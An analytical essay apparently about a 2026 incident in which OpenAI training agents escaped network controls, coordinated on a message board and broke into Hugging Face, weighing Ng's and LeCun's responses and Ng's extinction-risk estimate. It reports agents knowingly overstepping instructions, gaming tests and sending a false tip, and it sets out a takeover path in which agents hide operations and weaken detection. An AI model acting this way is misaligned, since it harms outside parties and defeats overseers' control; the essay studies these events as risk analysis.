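The best-known part of the letter compares an agent to a hammer. Ng argues that if he misses a nail and dents the wall, the hammer is not at fault, and if he prompts an agent and it hacks into somebody's system, he is responsible. He objected to reporting that treats agents as people, and to AI companies that blame an "out-of-control agent" for what their own products do. He wanted to hold "the people building and/or using the hammer" responsible, not just the user, and in OpenAI's case the same company did both.

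This is a sensible view of blame, and OpenAI did not dispute it. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and listed its own mistakes. But deciding who is to blame does not settle how risky the agents are.

Responsibility can affect what systems do if the prospect of paying for damage makes developers more careful. This works only if victims can find out whom to blame. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch.

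Ng also provides the best objection to his own comparison. He writes that a hammer would be unsafe if its head randomly flew off in normal use, and in the next sentence he says that today's agentic systems "are not predictable". By that standard, they are not yet safe tools. Ng might well accept this, because his claim is about the future. He sees no reason why sound engineering can't make agents extremely safe. He is repeating the design claim, but with a frank admission about the present that most of his earlier reassurances lacked.

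His complaint about treating agents as people is fair, since words like "conspired" make the events sound more human than they were. But the main finding doesn't depend on such words. A program produced text stating that an action was outside its permissions, and then took the action. Anyone deciding where to use the program needs to know this, whether or not it has anything like a mind.

### Would a pause delay the fixes?

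Ng opposed a pause, arguing that rivals abroad would not slow down and that engineers have to discover problems in practice before they can fix them. He said that stopping the field for a decade would delay safety fixes by about a decade.

The incident supports part of this argument. OpenAI learned how much its training had rewarded cheating because the break-in led it to investigate. But the argument also assumes that safety work has to stop when work on stronger models does. OpenAI temporarily halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for good results, on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale.

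The events of early July also show the danger of hurrying. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after opening a security investigation, and the agents rebuilt their message board within about a day. If OpenAI had waited until it understood the first board, it would probably have prevented the break-in. A short halt to understand a fault is normal engineering, though these events don't justify stopping the whole field for ten years, the idea Ng was attacking. Ng likes to compare AI to aeroplanes, and aviation authorities ground an aircraft model when it crashes for reasons they can't explain.

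Six weeks later, his newsletter described the agents' behaviour more frankly than he had. Ng wrote the short introduction to The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), but the analysis of rogue agents that follows is the newsletter's. It says the agents recognised the intrusion as out of bounds and unethical and "forged ahead anyway", which Ng's letter does not mention. It also says developers must train persistent agents to stop when they can't finish a task within the rules. It still describes the agents' narrow goal of passing a test as reassuring and, like Ng, calls for better engineering rather than a pause.

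The narrow goal is less reassuring than the newsletter suggests. Russell's coffee robot also had a narrow goal, and the problem was how far it would go to achieve it.

### Were the agents doing what they were asked?

Forlini (2026) reported LeCun's reply for Fortune on 1 October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, quotes LeCun from that interview as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". LeCun blamed the sandboxes meant to contain them, which he described as "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

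If "asked" refers to the instructions, he is wrong. OpenAI had asked the agents only to break into one piece of software by one route. Before they broke into Hugging Face, several of them wrote that they had not been asked to.

OpenAI asked the agents to hack and they did, which may be all he meant. That explains why they had the skill and why they used it. But they also hacked systems outside the task, so they did not do exactly what OpenAI asked.

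A more interesting reading is that the agents did what they were trained to do. OpenAI had rewarded models for getting results by forbidden means, and the resulting model looked for such means. This explanation is well supported, but it does not help LeCun's case, because Russell had warned him in 2019 about capable engineers who give a machine the wrong objective. OpenAI's engineers had written down the right rule, but the training rewarded something else, and they discovered the extent of the mismatch only after the break-in.

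LeCun could answer that this is what is wrong with language models. He had already complained to Bengio that they have no objectives, and in his design a rule such as "touch nothing outside the target server" would be a guardrail. An instruction in a prompt is much weaker, because the model can write that an action breaks the rule and still take that action. The July transcripts are good evidence for that part of his case, but they don't show that his design would do better, since nobody has tested its guardrails.

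### The attempt and its success

Ng and LeCun both put most of the blame on poor isolation, which explains why the agents succeeded but not why they tried.

According to OpenAI's records, an agent in training on 8 May could not open some files that its task required, so it tried to force its way onto the internet, but the isolation held. On 9 July, another agent tried to reach the internet and was blocked by OpenAI's network controls. It then looked for and found a way round them.

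The Batch's list of other incidents allows a rough comparison between models. Irregular, a security firm, set up its tests incorrectly, which let models from Google and Meta reach the internet. Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems by guessing or finding passwords, though Google says the models stopped each time before finishing. Meta's model changed a real website's database. The tasks may have differed, so this is weak evidence about which model is safer. But if Google's account is right, what happens after a model mistakenly gets internet access depends partly on the model.

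Another incident on The Batch's list is a harder case for LeCun. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to try out sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages, had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through the Philadelphia police's website. The model was already working on the web, so this could happen without any failure of isolation. Many useful agents also need outside access, for example to book flights or answer email, so isolation is a good answer for laboratory tests but only a partial one for the products that Ng encourages people to build.

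Other safeguards might have affected the attempt itself.

| Safeguard missing or inadequate in July | Would it make agents try less? | Would it stop those that try? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong isolation | Not by itself | Yes, while it holds | An attempt to get out failed in May, and later ones succeeded |
| Monitors that read the agents' reasoning | Not by itself | Probably, if staff respond in time | OpenAI says they would have raised the alarm more than a day early |
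| The standing instructions and control software used in ChatGPT | Yes, by a large factor | Not by itself | In a later test, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 |
| Training to stop when a task is impossible | That is the aim | No | OpenAI is still expanding it |

The third row is the best evidence from the affair for the design claim. The setup OpenAI already uses in an ordinary product made the same kind of misconduct far rarer, without stronger containment. Ng could have made a much stronger argument from this result than from his laptop example.

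Even a hundredfold reduction would have left 7 of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the credentials that started the attack. However, seven agents would have had far fewer peers to copy, and many of the agents that joined in July did so because others already had. OpenAI also reports only that the reduction *can* be this large, based on one test that it built with this incident in mind. The result is weaker evidence of how the same models would behave on a different task with a different temptation.

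The Batch says that Hugging Face's analysis traced the agents' actions mostly to buggy test setups and monitoring. Such bugs gave the agents the opportunity, but a log of their actions on Hugging Face's servers can't show much about why they set out to get there. OpenAI, which could read the models' reasoning, cited both the models' own behaviour and its own security failures.

### Can an unsafe technology cause "zero concerns"?

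It is slightly unclear what LeCun has zero concerns about. Fortune's headline applies the phrase to human extinction, while Constantin applies it to the recent rogue incidents and says LeCun does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

Either way, the phrase is surprising given his long-standing view that language models are inherently unsafe because fine-tuning can never cover every situation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were language models with tools, so one might expect him to say he had foreseen the break-in.

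He repeated his reassurance in Seoul on 12 October, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had been talking about losing control of AI and the need to slow down. 박, reporting for the Korean news site iNews24, quotes him as saying that an AI takeover is just science fiction and that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

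These statements are consistent if "unsafe" and "concern" refer to harms of different sizes. On this reading, language models will sometimes do damage, so people should keep them contained and eventually replace them with something better, but they are too limited to take over the world. Fine-tuning prevents most dangerous answers, which is good enough for a chatbot but not for a machine that has to be safe by construction. LeCun can then regard the July break-in as a preventable accident with a poor technology and still not fear extinction.

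This is probably what he means, and it is consistent. It works better for the headline's version of "zero concerns" than for Constantin's. People who live on the same street as a car with bad brakes have good reason to be concerned about it, even though it won't end civilisation. Hugging Face did nothing to provoke the agents, and it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and call in the police.

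Two of his remarks in Seoul are also less reassuring than he intended. He said that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Breaking into computers is a software skill, so his exception covers what the agents did. He also mentioned fine-tuning models against dangerous answers, but that concerns what a model says to a user rather than what it does. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds and still carried it out.

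A bigger problem for LeCun is that his explanation of the incidents weakens his old reassurance that anyone clever enough to build superhuman machines would know better than to give them unlimited power. OpenAI's models are not superhuman in the sense he meant, and nobody gave them unlimited power. But he now accounts for their break-in by saying that many of the labs don't understand basic security. Blaming incompetent developers makes it harder for him to rely on competent ones to keep stronger machines safe.

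## Does Ng's one-in-ten-million estimate hold once agents are common?

Ng and LeCun usually dismiss the danger of AI takeover with comparisons to hammers, aeroplanes or cars without brakes, but Ng has also given a numerical estimate. In December 2023, about three months before he began promoting agentic workflows, he told a US Senate forum that AI had roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of wiping out humanity within a century.

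Ng (2023) arrived at the figure with a rough calculation called a Fermi estimate. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he listed three steps that would have to happen, guessed the chance of each and multiplied the chances.

| Step | Ng's estimate | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 1 in 1,000 | Advanced systems already know that people want them to obey laws and avoid harm |
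| Other leading systems fail to spot it and stop it | Less than 1 in 100 | Companies, academics and society are getting better at identifying AI risks |
| It gains the means to kill everyone | Less than 1 in 100 | Nuclear weapons and similar tools have safeguards |

Multiplying 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 gives 1 in 10 million. Ng added that at that rate, AI would wipe out humanity about once in a billion years. He called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, and he asked Congress to fund government agencies to do more rigorous calculations. But he also wrote that he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

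Ng's estimate is more useful than his remark that he didn't "get" extinction fears, because people who disagree can say which step they would change and by how much.

Ng's opinion was much the same in September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. He told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). In *Rogue AI aren't science fiction anymore*, the technology journalist Robert Hart drew a seemingly opposite lesson from the break-in. Both can be right, because Hart was writing about systems escaping human control, while Ng was talking about human extinction.

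### What the steps have to do with agents

Ng illustrated the first step with an AI that is asked to reduce carbon emissions and decides that the best way is to wipe out humans. A chatbot could only describe that plan to someone, but an agent that works on emissions for weeks, choosing its own steps, could start to carry it out. The second step depends on how many other systems are monitoring the rogue one and how much they differ from it. The third depends on what people have connected their agents to.

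Ng thinks the first step is unlikely because the systems understand what people mean. This is a good answer to older stories in which a machine misunderstands an order and follows it too literally. Today's language models understand that a request to cut emissions isn't permission to kill anyone.

But a system can know a rule without following it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing, but it won't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even after it learns what people mean by "good" and "right". LeCun's planner, which keeps its predictions separate from its objectives, could likewise predict that people will object to a plan and still give their objection no weight.

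Language models aren't divided so neatly, but some of the agents in July wrote that the attack was outside their instructions and then joined it. Knowing the rules still helps, because developers can train a model to act on what it knows, and OpenAI's ordinary product setup made similar misconduct far rarer. So Ng needs evidence of how reliably training gets models to act on what they know, but he mostly gave the Senate evidence of what they know. He also cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had found AI very good at avoiding accidental harm, but that was in 2023, when few systems were acting on their own.

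### Other inputs

The total is very sensitive to the guesses that go into it.

| Change to Ng's inputs | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Result per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| A rogue system is less likely | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 billion |
| A rogue system is more likely | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
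| A rogue system is more likely, and the watching systems share its flaw | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |

The new inputs are illustrations, and none of these results is a forecast. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to an average of 800 deaths per century, which hardly any government would treat as a priority. A 1 in 2,000 chance amounts to 4 million. Changing two guesses is enough to move from the first estimate to the second, so it matters whether anything could justify those changes.

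### One system or a thousand

Counting each system separately can raise the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Ng wrote of "one of the world's top AI systems" going rogue, which could mean any of them or a particular one. If each leading system independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going rogue, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for 100 systems and 63% for 1,000. Five companies that each released two leading models a year would release 1,000 in a century.

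If Ng meant a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 1,000 models goes rogue, his estimate holds, but each model can then have only about a 1 in a million chance of doing so. That is a demanding standard for any engineering process, and knowing that people want laws obeyed doesn't seem enough to meet it.

However, it would be wrong to put the number of running agents into the formula, because thousands of them may run on the same model and share whatever training gave it, good or bad. METR says that OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. Even if there were only 20,000, that is 3.5%. At that rate, about 19 of the 533 agents that were on the message board before the attack began would have joined, but at least 480 did. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat, so they weren't typical, but they also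 copied one another. A low average rate across all agents can therefore hide a very high rate in one group.

### Steps that fail together

Shared training also matters for Ng's second step. If seven systems watch for a rogue and each independently misses it half the time, all seven will miss it less than once in a hundred times, which is about what Ng assumed. But seven copies of the same model will all miss it together half the time, just as guardrails that rely on one world model fail together, which is why the table lists 1 in 2.

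The July agents did a poor job of keeping watch, but nobody had assigned them to do it. AI helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion, so a 1 in 2 failure rate may be too pessimistic for systems assigned to look for trouble.

Multiplying the probabilities has a more general problem. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second *given that the first has happened*. If a leading system has gone rogue, something developers didn't expect has already gone wrong, and the same failure may have affected the safeguards.

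For example, suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the training methods all the leading developers use have a hidden flaw. If the flaw exists, a system goes rogue with probability 1 in 10, and the other systems miss it half the time. If it doesn't, no system goes rogue, and the others would miss a rogue only once in 200 times. Averaged over both cases, the chance that a system goes rogue is 1 in 1,000 and the chance that the others miss a rogue is about 1 in 100, which match Ng's figures for his first two steps. Multiplying these averages gives 1 in 100,000. But rogues appear only when the flaw exists, so the correct probability is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 1 in 2,000. Including Ng's third step makes the total 1 in 200,000, which is fifty times his estimate even though each of his averages was right.

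Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for many years, named this kind of mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016. His example was a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and concluded that Trump's overall chance was about 2%. Trump got through the first four. By Silver's numbers, he then had a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump's success in the earlier stages had made it plain that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.

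Yudkowsky also pointed out that people avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. That criticism doesn't apply to Ng, who used only three steps and was willing to give extreme figures.

Yudkowsky had also attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of reviving frozen bodies. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), saying that his own figures were all conditional on the earlier steps. He added that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each stage, and that this works better than guessing the total. He conceded that it's hard to properly imagine that several surprising things have already happened.

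This verdict seems right. The multiplication is sound, and Ng's second step assumes that a system has gone rogue, so he may have meant it to be conditional. But he justified it by saying that society is getting better at identifying AI risks, which would be just as true if no system had gone rogue.

### Paths left out

Ng's three steps describe one way AI could cause extinction. He acknowledged that they leave out rogue systems that aren't leading ones. They also leave out that several weaker systems might act together, or that a system might do lethal damage while pursuing another goal.

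The paths Ng left out matter only if at least one of them is much more likely than the path he counted. Ten paths with a chance of 1 in 10 million each would add up to only about 1 in a million.

People who worry about AI can make the reverse mistake, as a forum writer called TFD argues in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Suppose there are 20 separate paths to disaster, each with a true chance of 0.1%, for a total of 2%. Someone who is reluctant to put any of them below 1% will arrive at 20%. TFD notes that people seldom do this sum explicitly and more often say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, leaving the listener to imagine a large total.

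### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith put probabilities on the premises of his version of the risk argument in April 2021, when he was at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. He also multiplied his probabilities together, but he estimated each one assuming that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand how gaining power would help them | 65% |
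| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

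Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. The original report is now dated, since companies have been selling agents for some time. A reader who now regards the first two premises as settled, and keeps his probabilities for the other four, also gets about 10%.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his estimate was uncertain. With low and high values for each premise, his result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He noted that his friends and colleagues were heavily selected for being worried about AI, and that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong. To check whether using six premises had pushed the answer down, he redid the estimate with three and again got about 5%, though he admitted he was already used to thinking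 in terms of six. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the reviewer still thought that dividing the risk into steps led Carlsmith and his readers to underestimate it.

Carlsmith's 5% is roughly 500,000 times Ng's figure, but Ng estimated the chance that AI kills everyone, while Carlsmith's estimate includes outcomes in which people permanently lose power but survive. Ng's estimate also covers a century, twice as long as Carlsmith's.

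On a rough matching of their steps, Carlsmith and Ng disagree most about whether people could still stop AI systems that had turned against them. Carlsmith's first four premises, which end with AI systems seeking power and doing enormous damage, come to about 14%, some 135 times Ng's figure for a system going rogue. Carlsmith's last two premises come to 38%, which is 3,800 times the 1 in 10,000 for Ng's last two steps, that nobody stops the system and that it gains the means. Part of that larger gap comes from Ng's requirement that everyone dies, and part comes from his confidence in safeguards, which he supported with only a few sentences to the Senate.

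### What people concluded in 2026

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators METR sent to OpenAI, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the attack was far more severe than she had expected. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how far the agents had come in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not the probability of a takeover, and nobody has a way to measure that progress.

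She also described a path that Ng's steps don't cover. In it, agents set up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They then draw in newer and more capable models as the company hands over more of its work. By the time governments and armies depend on those models, the agents may be able to seize power. No agent needs to start with the goal of wiping out humanity. Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the hidden operation within six months, and called the rest plausible.

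Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 471* (2026) that he had become more worried about humans losing a conflict with machines because the agents communicated and acted selflessly. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Revell, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, 2026). Ng's estimate comes to about 1 in 250 million over those four years, so in practice Huang agrees with him.

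All of these are judgments, and the people who are worried have no more data on extinction than Ng does. Cotra had seen the transcripts, which gives her view some weight. But she also listed five things she had been badly wrong about a few weeks earlier, including how many agents took part and what they were trying to do, so even well-informed people can misjudge systems that already exist.

The incidents of 2026 also support Ng on one important point, since none is known to have involved a goal of harming humanity. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and METR found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They also didn't copy themselves elsewhere. *On the Loose* (2026), by the think tank FAI, points out that the models kept running on OpenAI's computers throughout.

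Ng's first step combines going rogue with having a lethal goal. Agents have now gone rogue, at least in the sense that they knowingly broke their instructions and attacked another company. To keep the probability of the whole step below 1 in 1,000, Ng has to rely almost entirely on lethal goals being rare, and the record so far doesn't establish whether they are rare enough. To be 95% sure from experience alone that fewer than 1 leading system in 1,000 would adopt such a goal, people would have to observe about 3,000 independently trained systems, all capable enough for the goal to show, without finding a single case.
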